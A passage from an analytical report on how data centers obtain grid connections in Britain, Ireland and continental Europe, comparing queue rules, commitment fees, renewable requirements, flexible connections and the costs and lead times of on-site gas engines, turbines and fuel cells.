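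A speculator could lose the whole fee if it fails to sell the site to a company that will build there and take over the fee. If its chance of a sale were one in five, it would lose the fee four times, on average, for every sale. To break even, it would need a profit on the sale of four times the fee, or £95 million at the lower rate and £285 million at the higher one, before the cost of raising the money. If its chance were one in two, it would need a profit equal to the fee.

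It is uncertain whether speculators can make such profits, and Ofgem says it can't determine what scarce network capacity is worth. The lower fee would probably deter a landowner with no financial backer, because few banks would guarantee £23.75 million for a site without a customer. It is less likely to deter a well-funded developer where buyers are competing for connections.

Fees elsewhere are much lower. Ofgem cites €40,000 per megawatt in Spain, which would come to €4 million for this project, and understands that the fee has had a limited effect on the Spanish data center queue. AEP Ohio's pipeline fell by more than half after Ohio imposed a much larger commitment. Both cases suggest that the size of the commitment matters, although neither used Ofgem's design.

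The fee would come on top of the security that transmission customers already provide for their connections. Ofgem calculated that 19 data center projects would owe a median security of 7.9% of construction costs under current transmission rules. For a £950 million project, that is about £75 million, more than the highest proposed fee. A separate rule change recommended by an industry panel in July 2026 would cut the average security to about 0.2%, or £1.9 million for the same project. If Ofgem approved both changes and chose the lower fee, many transmission projects might put up less money than they do now.

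This seems to conflict with the claim that a place in the queue is cheap. The likely explanation is that the existing security covers what the network company spends on the connection. A developer that leaves before much work has begun should lose little of that security, but would lose the entire commitment fee.

### AI Growth Zones and strategic projects

After weak projects are removed, someone still has to decide which of the remaining ones should connect first. The government wants to make that decision for the projects it considers most important.

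One way to get a connection is to build in an AI Growth Zone, an area the government has selected for large AI data centers, where it has promised help with planning and power. *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, by the parliamentary research office POST, lists five zones and £28.2 billion of planned investment. The government plans to reserve grid capacity for the zones, partly by reallocating capacity that speculative projects give up, and to let developers there build some of their own high-voltage equipment.

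The government consulted on the necessary changes in March 2026, in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that ministers, rather than Ofgem or NESO, would decide which projects count as strategic and get priority access to capacity. Projects with that status could overtake those without it. Data centers might also have to fit a national plan in the second round of applications after NESO reopens the process, according to Stephenson Harwood. That requirement would be closer to the test of need that power plants already face.

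The consultation closed in April. A 2025 law gives the government and Ofgem streamlined powers, until December 2028, to change the connection rules (CMS, *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform*, 2026), so legal procedure should be less of an obstacle. But a place in an AI Growth Zone doesn't yet guarantee a connection by a particular year.

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on 28 October, estimates that the country needs 6 GW of AI data centers by 2030. The 8.2 GW with connection dates by 2030 exceeds that estimate, but it includes data centers not used for AI, and some of it will be late or never built. Under the covenant, strategic data centers can qualify for extra government help if they meet tests on electricity costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security.

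In return, the government offers reserved connections and extra power capacity, and would allow on-site generation to "bridge the gap to grid connections" (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*). The title quotes Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, who considers the tests too weak. In Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*, lawyers say uncertainty about the conditions could complicate developers' investment decisions.

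Prioritizing projects changes the order of the queue but adds no capacity to the network. Ofgem is working on capacity separately and gave an update in *Demand Connections Reform* (June 2026). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, one idea is a flexible connection, where a data center accepts occasional limits on its power in return for connecting much sooner. Developers could also build more of the connection themselves, which would help where construction near the site causes the delay, but not where the wider network is full. Some developers have begun looking to the gas network instead, with around 117 active cases and enquiries.

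## Getting a grid connection in Ireland and continental Europe

Each European country runs its own connection queue, and the rules differ so much that a European average would mean little. Ireland reopened its grid to new data centers in December 2025, after effectively closing it to them for about four years. Norway closed its grid to new data centers in November 2026. Spain has granted data centers permits for about 15 GW, several times what the industry expects to connect by 2030.

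Freshfields' *Powering the AI boom* (2026) describes a broad European shift from "first come, first served" to "first ready, first served", the same principle as Britain's Gate 2 test. Ireland and Spain also consider where a data center's electricity will come from, and Ireland's approach may lead developers to build gas plants even when they are in no hurry.

### Ireland

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the CRU, the country's energy regulator. EirGrid, which runs the transmission network, expects the share to reach 31% by 2034 from contracts data centers already hold. Their annual use would grow from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, equivalent to a steady draw rising from about 1.1 GW to about 1.7 GW. That is small next to the Texas queue, but Ireland's power system is small and short of both network capacity and power plants.

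In November 2021 the CRU told EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the local wires, to offer a data center a connection only if doing so fit the needs of the electricity system. The regulator said a moratorium would not be appropriate, but according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, its connection criteria were so onerous that they amounted to one.

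The CRU replaced them on 12 December 2025 (DLA Piper, *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy*, 2026). The new policy covers every new application from a data center (Arthur Cox, *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland*, 2025).

Applicants in Ireland must meet set conditions, but they aren't ranked against each other. The grid operators first check whether the site is on a constrained part of the network, whereas they previously assessed whole regions. The data center must also provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the most it may draw from the grid and takes part in the wholesale electricity market. The developer also needs a credible plan to match at least 80% of the site's annual demand with electricity from additional renewable projects in the Republic. Wind and solar farms that have had state support contracts don't count.

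Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) gives 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW) as the threshold for dispatchable capacity, which can run on demand. Nearly any AI data center would exceed that threshold.

A data center that draws a steady 100 MW would need 100 MW of generation or storage. It would use about 0.88 TWh a year, and additional renewables would have to match 0.7 TWh of that. If Irish wind farms average 30% of their maximum output, this would take about 270 MW of wind capacity. The developer would therefore be responsible, directly or through contracts, for generating and storage capacity totaling more than three times the data center's demand.

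### Does the Irish rule lead to gas?

The rule doesn't require gas, since the CRU's wording, "generation and/or storage", also allows batteries. In *Ireland's new Large Energy Users (LEUs) connection policy* (2026), A&L Goodbody expects the policy to encourage investment in storage and renewable gas as well as dispatchable plants. BloombergNEF still thinks the rules are likely to stimulate investment in gas.

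That seems right for most large sites. A 100 MW, 400 MWh battery lasts four hours at full power, while calm, dark weather can last for days. A gas plant can run as long as it has fuel, replace the backup generators a data center would otherwise buy, and earn money by selling electricity. But this argument is based on incentives, and there has been little time to test it against actual projects, since the grid operators had until 31 March 2026 to publish the application process.

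The 80% renewable requirement limits gas use less than it seems to, because it applies to the year as a whole. A developer can contract for more wind power than the site needs in a windy month and burn gas in a calm one. How often the gas plant runs will depend mostly on the wholesale price of electricity and the price of gas. The developer also has six years to comply, starting when the site is energized, according to Matheson. A data center energized in 2030 would have until 2036.

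Irish gas plants are weak evidence that grid delays cause developers to build gas, because a developer in Ireland would need dispatchable capacity even if it could connect tomorrow. In northern Virginia, a developer might build a plant to avoid waiting seven years. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) describes an obligation to supply homes and businesses too, so the Irish plants would work alongside the grid, unlike the off-grid plants that some US developers propose.

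The two causes overlap, because the CRU adopted the rule partly in response to a constrained network and the country's need for more reliable generation. The rule may in turn lead to the gas plant. But a faster grid connection would not remove the obligation, and this matters for BloombergNEF's argument that faster connections are the main way to avoid on-site gas.

### Spain: many permits, few connections

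The Spanish government approved new rules for data centers on 20 November 2026. Data centers then held permits for 15 GW, and another 20 GW was in the queue, according to Público's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). *La red eléctrica, un cuello de botella para la industria* (Roca, 2026) reports that the industry expects to connect only 3 to 4 GW by 2030. Spain's digital ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026), estimates that the country's AI strategy needs 3.5 to 4 GW of power by 2030, about a quarter of the capacity that already has permits.

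In October, data centers held 6,328 MW of access on the transmission network, 34% of all the access that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had granted to electricity users. None of the data centers' capacity was in service (Economía Digital, *Los centros de datos concentran el 34% de la capacidad de acceso*, 2026). The rest of the 15 GW is presumably on local networks.

Permit holders in Spain have five years to start using their capacity, according to Red Eléctrica (2026), and many of the permits are recent, so the lack of connections doesn't prove that the grid is slow. The five years are a deadline for the developer, not the time a data center waits to connect.

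New applicants in Spain do face a shortage. In February 2026 Red Eléctrica had room for more demand at only 25% of its nodes, the substations where large users connect. Limited line capacity is only part of the reason. Equipment connected through power electronics may switch itself off when the network voltage dips for an instant, and if many large sites did so together, the sudden loss of demand could destabilize the system. Red Eléctrica therefore limits how much new demand it will accept at many nodes. New rules requiring sites to stay connected through such dips could free some capacity without new lines, and Red Eléctrica expects to be able to accept notably more demand once they take effect.

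### How Spain's tenders work

Spain still serves applicants by date where there is room for everyone. When someone applies for a high-voltage node that is eligible for a tender, Red Eléctrica publishes the request and gives others a month to apply. If the node can't serve all of them, Red Eléctrica suspends their applications and the government holds a tender. A company that misses that deadline can't join later.

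BOE's *Resolución de 11 de julio de 2025* (2025), published in the official state gazette, sets out the rules of the first tender, which covered eight nodes. The rules sorted applicants by type before giving them any points. Hydrogen producers and industrial users came first, and data centers got only what was left. The government reasoned that an electric steel furnace replaces fossil fuel, while a data center mostly adds round-the-clock demand, some of which gas plants will have to meet when there is little wind or sun.

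Points decided the order only among applicants with equal priority. An applicant scored 0.4 points for every two months it beat the five-year deadline by. It could score up to five points for its own renewable generation and up to five more for long-term renewable contracts, plus points for avoided emissions and for investment per megawatt. Offering to pay more did not improve its position. Each bidder had to deposit €75,000 per megawatt on top of the ordinary deposit for a connection permit. The largest request allowed was 500 MW, so a 1,000 MW data center could not have bid.

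BOE's *Resolución de 24 de febrero de 2026* (2026) reports that five industrial projects, including a steel plant, a copper works and a car factory, won a total of 928 MW. The only data center still in the competition at the end, a 200 MW project by the solar company Solaria at the Brazatortas node, won no capacity.

Brazatortas had 1,217 MW available and the winning steel plant took 500 MW, which left more than three times what Solaria wanted. But the node had only one free connection point for a new user, and Solaria lost because the steel plant had priority for it. The unused megawatts went back to the ordinary process, which allocates capacity by date of application.

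Four other applicants filed no documents and dropped out. Three, including ACS DC Infra, have names that suggest they are data center businesses. A company that knows it will rank behind any factory has little reason to put down €75,000 per megawatt, though these three may have had other reasons to leave.

The tenders are also slow. This one took seven months from announcement to result, and Red Eléctrica's *Relación de nudos susceptibles de convocatoria de concurso de capacidad de acceso* (2026) lists many nodes that were still waiting for theirs in May 2026. The entry for one node, Villanueva de Gállego in Aragon, is dated July 2024, so its applicants had apparently waited more than 22 months for a tender to begin. Small projects are delayed too. In July 2025, Red Eléctrica suspended an application by Ignis Data for just 1 MW near Málaga because the node was due for a tender, according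 to the regulator CNMC.

### Spain's new conditions for data centers

BloombergNEF writes that Spain ranks grid applications by sustainability criteria, which fairly describes the tenders. The decree of November 2026 instead sets conditions that a data center must meet wherever it connects, even if nobody else wants the capacity.

Its legal basis is a decree-law that took effect on 22 March 2026 and changed the access rules for large electricity users in general (Latham & Watkins, *New Grid Access Rules in Spain*, 2026). The law gives strategic projects priority at full nodes and lets the government withdraw permits from data centers that don't meet sustainability criteria (Andersen, 2026). It also introduces a charge for reserving capacity (BOE, 2026), which should make it more expensive to hold a permit without building.

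The data center decree then set the criteria. The August draft required sites of 1 MW or more to get at least 80% of their electricity from additional renewable plants, matched hour by hour, according to pv magazine's *Spain to require data centers to source 80% of electricity from renewables* (2026). A revised draft in October gave data centers five years to reach 80% in every hour. It also made them the first users to lose power automatically in a grid emergency (El Español's *El Gobierno mantiene el pulso a los centros de datos* (2026)). The version that ministers approved keeps the 80% requirement, Público reports, and also sets requirements on efficiency and digital sovereignty, according to Euronews' *España endurece los requisitos energéticos para los centros de datos* (2026).

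Hourly matching is much stricter than Ireland's annual version. In Ireland, a 100 MW data center could run entirely on gas for a calm week and make up for it later. Under the Spanish drafts, gas could supply no more than 20 MW of that data center's demand in any hour after the five years ended. A solar farm alone wouldn't be enough because it produces nothing at night, so the developer would need wind, batteries or both. If the final rule keeps the hourly test, a Spanish developer could still use gas as a backup but would struggle to justify it as the main supply.

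The economist Diego Rodríguez Rodríguez criticized the draft in October. His paper *Una nota sobre las implicaciones del Proyecto de Real Decreto* (2026) calls the renewable requirement disproportionate, and also discriminatory because a factory with the same pattern of demand would not have to meet it. He has a point as far as the grid is concerned, since a megawatt uses the same capacity on a line whoever consumes it. The government bases its case on emissions and on data centers having asked for far more than the country expects to need.

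He also thinks the draft could lead to lawsuits, because it would change the conditions of permits that developers already hold. The holder of an unused permit would have six months to show that it met the conditions or lose both the permit and the deposit. It could avoid the penalty by giving up the permit during an exit period. The rule would probably remove more of the 15 GW than any tender, though it might also remove some serious projects.

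The decree may not last in its present form. The government approved it nine days before a general election, and the regional governments of Madrid and Aragon announced legal challenges, according to Qué!'s *Real decreto de centros de datos* (2026).

### Germany

German data centers compete mostly with batteries for grid connections. By 30 September 2025, companies had asked to connect about 211 GW to the transmission network, according to the grid operators' draft of their new procedure, *Reifegradverfahren für Netzanschlüsse an das Übertragungsnetz* (2026). Batteries accounted for much of the increase in requests. Baker McKenzie's *Germany maturity evaluation procedure for transmission grid connections* (2026) puts requests to local networks at another 569 GW. The old rule handled applications in the order they arrived, so a battery developer with little more than an idea could hold capacity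 that a data center with land and customers wanted. The operators warned in a position paper, ÜNB (2026), that connection capacity would stay limited in the short and medium term.

Germany's transmission grid operators switched to a new procedure on 1 April 2026 for large users and storage, including data centers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From first come to first ready*. Applicants submit their projects by a common deadline. The operators reject those that miss the minimum requirements, score the rest and assign capacity to the highest-scoring ones. They then calculate the effect on the network and make offers. An applicant has a month to accept by paying a deposit. If it doesn't, the operators check whether another applicant can take its place. Jahns (2026) sets out these steps in slides for 50Hertz, the operator in eastern Germany.

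The score has four parts, each worth 25%, in the February version summarized in Gleiss Lutz's *Minimum requirements & maturity-level prioritisation* (2026):

- Land and permits. An option on the site is enough to apply, but a developer that owns or leases it is further along and scores better.
- Technical planning, including the design of the substation and the route of the line to it.
- The company itself: its substance, its finances and the equipment it has ordered.
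- Benefits to the network, which the operators measure by how many technologies share the connection.

A data center that applies alone would get no points for the last part. If it shares its connection with one other technology, such as a battery, it gets one point. Projects that combine three technologies score higher, and those that also install surplus generating capacity get the full three points. So German developers, like Irish ones, have a reason to put generation on site regardless of how long they would otherwise wait. The reason is weaker in Germany, because a project can win capacity there without on-site generation.

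Applying for a grid connection in Germany is cheap. The fee is €50,000, and the deposit is €1,500 per megawatt, or €150,000 for a 100 MW data center. Ofgem's proposal would require a British developer to put up at least £23.75 million for a project of that size. German applicants pay more later, in three installments toward the cost of construction, but only after the grid operators have chosen among them. Germany relies on documents to keep weak projects out, and BloombergNEF finds less evidence that maturity requirements work than that financial requirements do. But ranking projects against each other may work better than a minimum standard, because a weak project that meets the minimum can still lose.

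The procedure determines who gets capacity but not when the lines will be ready, and there is no sound national figure for how long a German data center waits. The government wants to go further and put a reformed connection procedure into law. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiewirtschaftsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), went to the upper house in August and names large batteries and data centers as new sources of heavy strain on the grid.

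### Norway

Norway has cheap hydropower and has usually produced more electricity than it needs, which made it attractive to data center developers. On 9 November 2026 the grid operator Statnett stopped reserving capacity for new data centers until at least August 2027, when it expects a new system to take effect.

Data centers in Norway had asked for about 34 GW of grid capacity, well above the country's peak demand of about 25 GW, according to figures from the consultancy Rystad Energy reported by Roca (2026) in *Noruega suspende las conexiones de centros de datos*. Only 0.8 GW of this was connected. Another 4.2 GW had reservations and 10.8 GW was on a waiting list. The remaining 18 GW, more than half the total, was at the stage of early inquiries and not yet in any queue.

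Statnett is using the pause to write technical requirements for when data centers must stay connected during disturbances, how fast they may change their demand and how far they must smooth out fluctuations. Red Eléctrica has much the same concerns, and SPP in the US already limits changes in large sites' demand to 20 MW a minute. Meanwhile, Statnett has stopped approving the technical design of new installations, which could delay projects that already have a reservation.

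### The Netherlands and France

The Netherlands is mainly short of network capacity, and large users in congested areas go on a waiting list. A framework adopted by the Dutch regulator ACM in 2024 lets grid operators move certain applicants up the list. Projects that relieve congestion come first, followed by safety services such as the police, and then basic needs such as housing and drinking water. An ordinary data center is in none of these groups, so it waits in date order, and priority applicants may move ahead of it. It might qualify for priority if it could relieve congestion, for example with its own batteries. The lists also include factories, shops and housing projects, so they are a poor guide to how long a data center would wait.

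Some large data centers couldn't be built in most of the Netherlands even if they were first in line for a grid connection. Since 2024, Dutch planning rules have barred data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and need 70 MW or more, except in two areas in the north of the country.

France exported 89 TWh more electricity than it imported in 2024, enough to run about 10 GW of data centers for a year, but developers lack sites where the network can deliver a large amount of power soon. The state-owned power company EDF has such sites next to its power plants, on land with existing grid links. In February 2025 it offered developers the first four, with about 2 GW between them.

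EDF chooses among bidders in a tender, and BloombergNEF notes that price is a factor, which it is not in the German and Spanish procedures. A developer that expects to earn more from starting early can offer more for the site. The bids therefore give some idea of what a quick connection is worth, which Ofgem said it could not determine for Britain. The estimate is rough because the bids also cover the land.

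EDF's tender favors the developers that can pay the most, unlike Spain's system, which favors those that avoid the most emissions. The tender covers only EDF's own land. Developers with sites elsewhere in France apply to the network operator in the usual way, and the tender is not evidence of how long that takes.

### What EU law would change

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. It had announced the law a year earlier as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying permits for data centers that use energy and water efficiently. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before the law applies. Spain's digital ministry presented the Spanish decree as an early version of measures still under debate at European level.

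In December 2025 the European Commission proposed legislation to speed up permits for power lines, storage and renewable plants, as part of its European Grids Package. Companies had told the Commission that slow and complicated permits, including those for grid connections, were one of the main reasons for delay. Guidance published with the package encourages countries to favor projects that are ready, but doesn't oblige them to.

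Faster permits would help with one stage of a connection, getting permission for the route of a new line. Developers would still have to wait for transformers and for the line to be built. The permit rules are also a directive, so each country has to write them into its own law after the EU adopts them. Developers applying for a connection now should plan around the national rules.

### The waits compared

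The figures in this table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the countries by speed. An empty cell means there is no reliable figure for data centers.

| Place | Wait or closure | What the figure measures | Date of figure | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Worst case for a new data center above 100 MW | 2024 | The utility's own procedure; PJM has no standard one for large loads |
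| US: Texas | About 1.5 to 6.5 years | From the Batch Zero deadline to the years for which ERCOT will allocate power | July 2026 | Joint study of projects that pass a test of maturity and commitment |
| Great Britain | After 2030, or no date yet, for 89% of queued capacity | Connection dates of data centers in the queue | December 2026 | Readiness test; priority for strategic projects and a commitment fee proposed |
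| Ireland | Closed in effect for about 4 years, now open | From the 2021 direction to the new policy | December 2025 | Location, matching generation or storage, and 80% additional renewables over the year |
| Netherlands | | | | Date of application, after priority groups |
| Germany | | | | Score for maturity, technical planning, finances and benefit to the network |
| France | | | | For EDF's own sites, a tender in which price counts |
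| Spain | More than 22 months so far | Time one node in Aragon had apparently waited for a tender to begin | May 2026 | Date of application, or a tender that puts data centers last; 80% renewables for all |
| Norway | Closed until at least August 2027 | Freeze on new reservations for data centers | November 2026 | New system in preparation |

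## Deciding whether to wait or build a gas plant

A data center takes about two years to build. A developer whose grid connection will take longer can wait for a firm connection, accept a flexible one and cover the interruptions itself, move to a site with spare capacity, or build a gas plant. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) explains that waiting is unattractive because every month of delay defers the return on the chips, which are worth far more than the power supply.

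### The four options

The connection times in the table come from two modeling studies. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) covers the US. The consultancy BCG's *Powering AI through grid-positive data centers* (Brijs, Geerinck and colleagues, 2026) covers northwest Europe. The times for gas plants come from Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026).

| Option | Time to full power | What the developer pays for | Main risk |
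|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a firm connection | 3–7 years in the US, 5–10 or more in northwest Europe | Network upgrades, and income that arrives late | The date slips |
| Take a flexible connection | About 2 years in the US, 2–4 in northwest Europe | Batteries, generators or lost computing time | Longer or more frequent cuts than planned |
| Move the site | Depends on the new site | New land and a second round of planning | Distance from users |
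| Build a gas plant | 1–2 years with engines, 3–7 with large turbines | The plant and its fuel | Late permits, equipment or gas; breakdowns |

Waiting for a grid connection costs the least upfront, and it suits a developer who hasn't ordered chips or promised a customer a date. But some waits are too long for almost any developer. Rabobank reports that in late 2025 AEP Ohio told PJM it could not reliably serve any of the 13 GW of new data centers in its territory until the last quarter of 2031.

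Moving works best for computing that doesn't have to be near its users. Brijs and colleagues include AI training and large jobs that don't need immediate answers. Live chatbot conversations are harder to move because distance adds delay. The consultants recommend the sites of closed factories, which may still have a large grid connection, and places where new power plants are coming. Companies chose sites for aluminum smelters in a similar way a century ago, building several beside hydroelectric dams. For Britain, BCG proposes a national market in "powered land". Moving doesn't help much if a developer has already bought land and won planning permission.

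### Flexible connections

Flexible connections work because the grid can often carry a data center's full load on all but the grid's worst days.

Brancucci and colleagues tested the idea for every hour of the year at six real candidate sites in one PJM utility's territory. Four of the sites lacked transmission capacity, and they assumed that PJM had no spare generation for any of them. The data center would take part of its supply on flexible terms and pay for new generating capacity to cover the rest. A 500 MW data center could then reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than with an ordinary connection. The grid could supply it for more than 99% of the year. For the other 40–70 hours, the site would use batteries or generators, or reduce its computing.

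Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The result depends on the developer finding generating capacity in time. The study assumes that new power plants take about five years to get through the connection queue, so the developer would have to sign up projects that are already well advanced or install its own equipment. A second or third data center on the same lines would have less spare capacity available than the first.

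The cuts caused by a lack of transmission would be rare, but each could last 4 to 16 hours. A typical four-hour battery would run out long before the longest cuts ended, so the site would need a much larger battery, generators or customers who can wait. Gas generators could cover the cuts, and at 70 hours a year they would burn less than 1% of the gas that a plant running all year burns.

In the most congested parts of Europe, a data center with a flexible connection may still need a gas plant, though one that runs for only part of the year. Brijs and colleagues modeled a connection that loses half its capacity for up to 30% of the year, or about 2,600 hours. Without backup, a data center would miss up to 8% of its computing. They estimate that each 1% missed costs 1.5–2% of profit, so the loss could reach 12–16% of profit. Rescheduling jobs would recover only about 20–60% of the missed computing.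 They conclude that batteries, renewables and rescheduling alone rarely cover the shortfall, so the site needs generation it can run on demand, usually with gas. Even so, they estimate that connecting up to three years earlier is worth as much as $8 million per MW.

The German think tank Agora Energiewende (2026) is more optimistic. With the consultancy Deloitte, it proposes that European data centers operate flexibly for just 120 hours a year, by using batteries and rescheduling work.

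A developer can plan for 70 or 120 hours without grid power, but would need a different site design for 2,600. The contract therefore needs to limit how often the operator may cut supply, by how much and for how long. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that in June utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines.

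Some computing customers already accept interruptions for a lower price. Google sells interruptible access to its Gemini models at about half the standard price, according to Brijs and colleagues. If more customers buy computing this way, data centers will find flexible grid connections easier to manage.

### Why few sites run on their own wind and solar

BloombergNEF says renewables have played an "extremely limited role" in on-site power because they need more land than gas and are harder to run on demand. Equipment prices and delivery times are not the main problem, since Rabobank gives solar a price of $1,150–1,600 per kilowatt (kW) and a delivery time of 18–36 months, which compares well with most gas equipment.

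A kilowatt of solar panels produces much less energy over a year than a kilowatt of gas engines. If panels in a sunny place average 25% of their maximum output, a site that draws a steady 100 MW needs 400 MW of them. At five acres per megawatt, they would cover 2,000 acres, or about three square miles. The panels alone would cost $460–640 million. The site would also need 1,400 MWh of batteries to get through a 14-hour winter night, and more for cloudy days.

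An off-grid solar site may also need extra spinning machines just to make its circuit breakers work reliably. Breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Holbrook and colleagues explain that engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but the electronics that connect panels and batteries supply no more than about twice theirs.

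Since June 2025, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a data center in Sparks, Nevada, mainly on solar power, using 12 MW of panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, even with the grid as backup. At that rate, the site would be without power for about 70 hours a year. The site is a useful demonstration, but the plants that developers want for AI are often a hundred times larger.

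Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* makes the best argument against gas, which is that clean power, better use of existing lines, flexible demand and efficiency could together remove the need for a rush to gas. This argument doesn't require a data center to run on its own solar panels, as the figures from Brancucci and colleagues illustrate. If the grid can supply a site for 99% of the year, the site needs only a little energy of its own, and the wind and solar farms can be wherever there is land.

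Their study also partly answers the complaint that grid-connected data centers raise everyone else's bills. In their model, each GW of new data centers adds $764 million to the system's supply costs. Making 20% of the supply flexible avoids $78 million of that, and the data center's own payments for capacity and energy cover another $655 million, leaving $31 million uncovered.

Batteries are central to this approach. Burnand and Hitchcock (2026) point out in *The Storage Solution* that batteries can add capacity quickly and provide backup without local pollution. Canary Media's *Want 24/7 clean power for data centers?* covers a proposal to use giant heat batteries charged with clean power, but Brijs and colleagues consider the newer kinds of long-duration storage unproven at scale.

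Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) also argue in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* that connecting to the grid is cleaner and cheaper than on-site gas, and fast enough. Their claim about speed holds only where a utility offers a flexible connection and the developer can find the capacity to go with it. Elsewhere, developers who choose the grid over gas still face a wait of several years.

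### The machines

An on-site gas plant can use turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. Turbines burn gas to spin a shaft, and they range from jet engines adapted for ground use to machines that weigh hundreds of tons. Piston engines, also called reciprocating engines, work like car engines but are much larger. Fuel cells combine gas with oxygen in a chemical reaction, without burning it.

Most of the figures below come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), Holbrook and colleagues, and Rabobank. The costs for large turbines also draw on Martos (2026), who tracks gas plants for the research group Global Energy Monitor. Efficiency is the share of the gas's energy that becomes electricity.

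| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Cost per kW | From order to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engine | 0.5–4.5 MW (high-speed), 5–20 MW (medium-speed) | 38–43% | $1,700–2,000 | 12–24 months |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 33–40% | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months in late 2025, probably longer now |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–115 MW | 33–40% | $1,700–2,000 | 12–36 months in early 2026, probably longer now |
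| Large turbine, simple-cycle | About 400 MW | 33–40% | About $1,375 | 3–7 years |
| Large turbine, combined-cycle | Up to 1,000 MW or more per plant | About 60% | $2,000–2,500 | 3–7 years |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 | From 3 months |

We inferred the efficiency of simple-cycle turbines from Pandey and colleagues' statement that a combined-cycle plant gets 50–80% more electricity from the same gas. Individual turbine models can fall outside the range.

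Delivery times are the least certain figures in the table, and those for turbines are getting longer. Holbrook and colleagues reported in September 2026 that manufacturers had no free slots until after 2030, because data center developers compete with utilities for the same machines. They don't distinguish between large and small turbines. A developer who needs power sooner can rent truck-mounted units, buy refurbished ones or take over another company's place in line. In one deal for a place in line, the buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% more once all costs were included.

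The turbine shortage has pushed developers toward piston engines. Martos found that the engine capacity planned for US data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW, nearly a quarter of the gas capacity planned for them. Utilities buy fewer engines, and engines need less of the heat-resistant alloy that limits turbine production. More than half of the gas projects tied to data centers have no named manufacturer. Many of these developers probably haven't ordered anything yet, in which case the 12-to-24-month wait hasn't started.

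Engines are small, so a large site needs hundreds of them. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a plant with 500 engines, each serviced every 2,000 hours, would need about 40 services a week.

Fuel cells are quick to install and emit little air pollution apart from carbon dioxide, which can make permits easier to get. But they cost about twice as much as engines, and the cells need replacing every five or six years. Nearly all orders go to one company, Bloom Energy, and in late 2025 the largest fuel-cell plants in operation produced only tens of megawatts.

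A combined-cycle plant gets roughly 50% more electricity than an engine from the same gas, so it would be the clear choice on fuel alone. But Pandey and colleagues observe that the supplier with open production slots and a believable schedule tends to get the order, almost regardless of the other specifications. Some developers plan to start with small machines and keep them as backup once a large combined-cycle plant is ready.

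### How many machines a site needs

The size of each machine determines how much spare capacity a plant needs to cover breakdowns and maintenance. A 100 MW load needs 24 engines of 4.25 MW running. With three spares, the plant has 27 engines and a nameplate capacity of about 115 MW. The same load needs four 30 MW turbines running, and two spares bring the nameplate capacity to 180 MW.

At $1,700–2,000 per kW, the engines would cost about $195–230 million and the aircraft-derived turbines $306–360 million. Each engine outage also removes less capacity. With four engines out, the remaining 23 can still supply almost 98 MW, while losing three turbines leaves three that can supply only 90 MW.

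The difference shrinks as a site grows. A 1,000 MW load needs 34 of the 30 MW turbines running, and even six spares would bring the plant's total capacity to only 1,200 MW. With 400 MW turbines, the same load needs three running, and two spares would bring the total to 2,000 MW. Large turbines are therefore poorly suited to a site that has to supply itself, unless smaller machines, batteries or the grid can replace the lost output when one stops.

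Developers don't always run engines at full power. Pandey and colleagues describe a plant for a 200 MW site with 26 engines of 11 MW each, or 286 MW, which is 43% more than the site's demand. Normally 23 of the engines run at about 80% of full power, which reduces wear and lets the others take over quickly if one fails. Their turbine version has nine 30 MW units, or 270 MW, which is 35% more than demand. It would need one or two more units in a hot climate, where turbines lose power.

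Comparing a plant's capacity with the demand from computers alone overstates its spare capacity. In Shackelford County, Texas, a 2.3 GW plant will serve 1.4 GW of computing, so its capacity is 64% larger than the computing load. Most of the difference covers cooling and other equipment on the hottest days, and only about 10–17% is spare capacity.

If all 181 GW of nameplate capacity in BloombergNEF's count had the same margins as the two 200 MW designs, it would supply about 127–134 GW of data center demand. At Shackelford's ratio, it would run about 110 GW of computers. These conversions are rough because the count also includes large combined-cycle plants and sites that will use the grid as backup.

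Many plants also need batteries, because the power demand of AI computers can rise or fall by many megawatts within a second, faster than an engine or turbine can respond. Liberty Energy told investors that its data center clients install battery power equal to 50% of their gas capacity on average, according to Holbrook and colleagues. For the 115 MW engine plant, that would be about 57 MW of batteries.

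### What an early start is worth

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the plant would cost $5 billion and that each GW of computing would bring in up to $100 billion a year in revenue. At the 90% gross margin they assume, $100 billion in revenue would yield $90 billion in gross profit, or $247 million a day, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days.

The arithmetic is correct, and the $5 billion doesn't look too low. At Shackelford's ratio, 1 GW of computing needs 1.64 GW of engines, which would cost $2.8–3.3 billion and leave $1.7–2.2 billion for batteries and electrical equipment.

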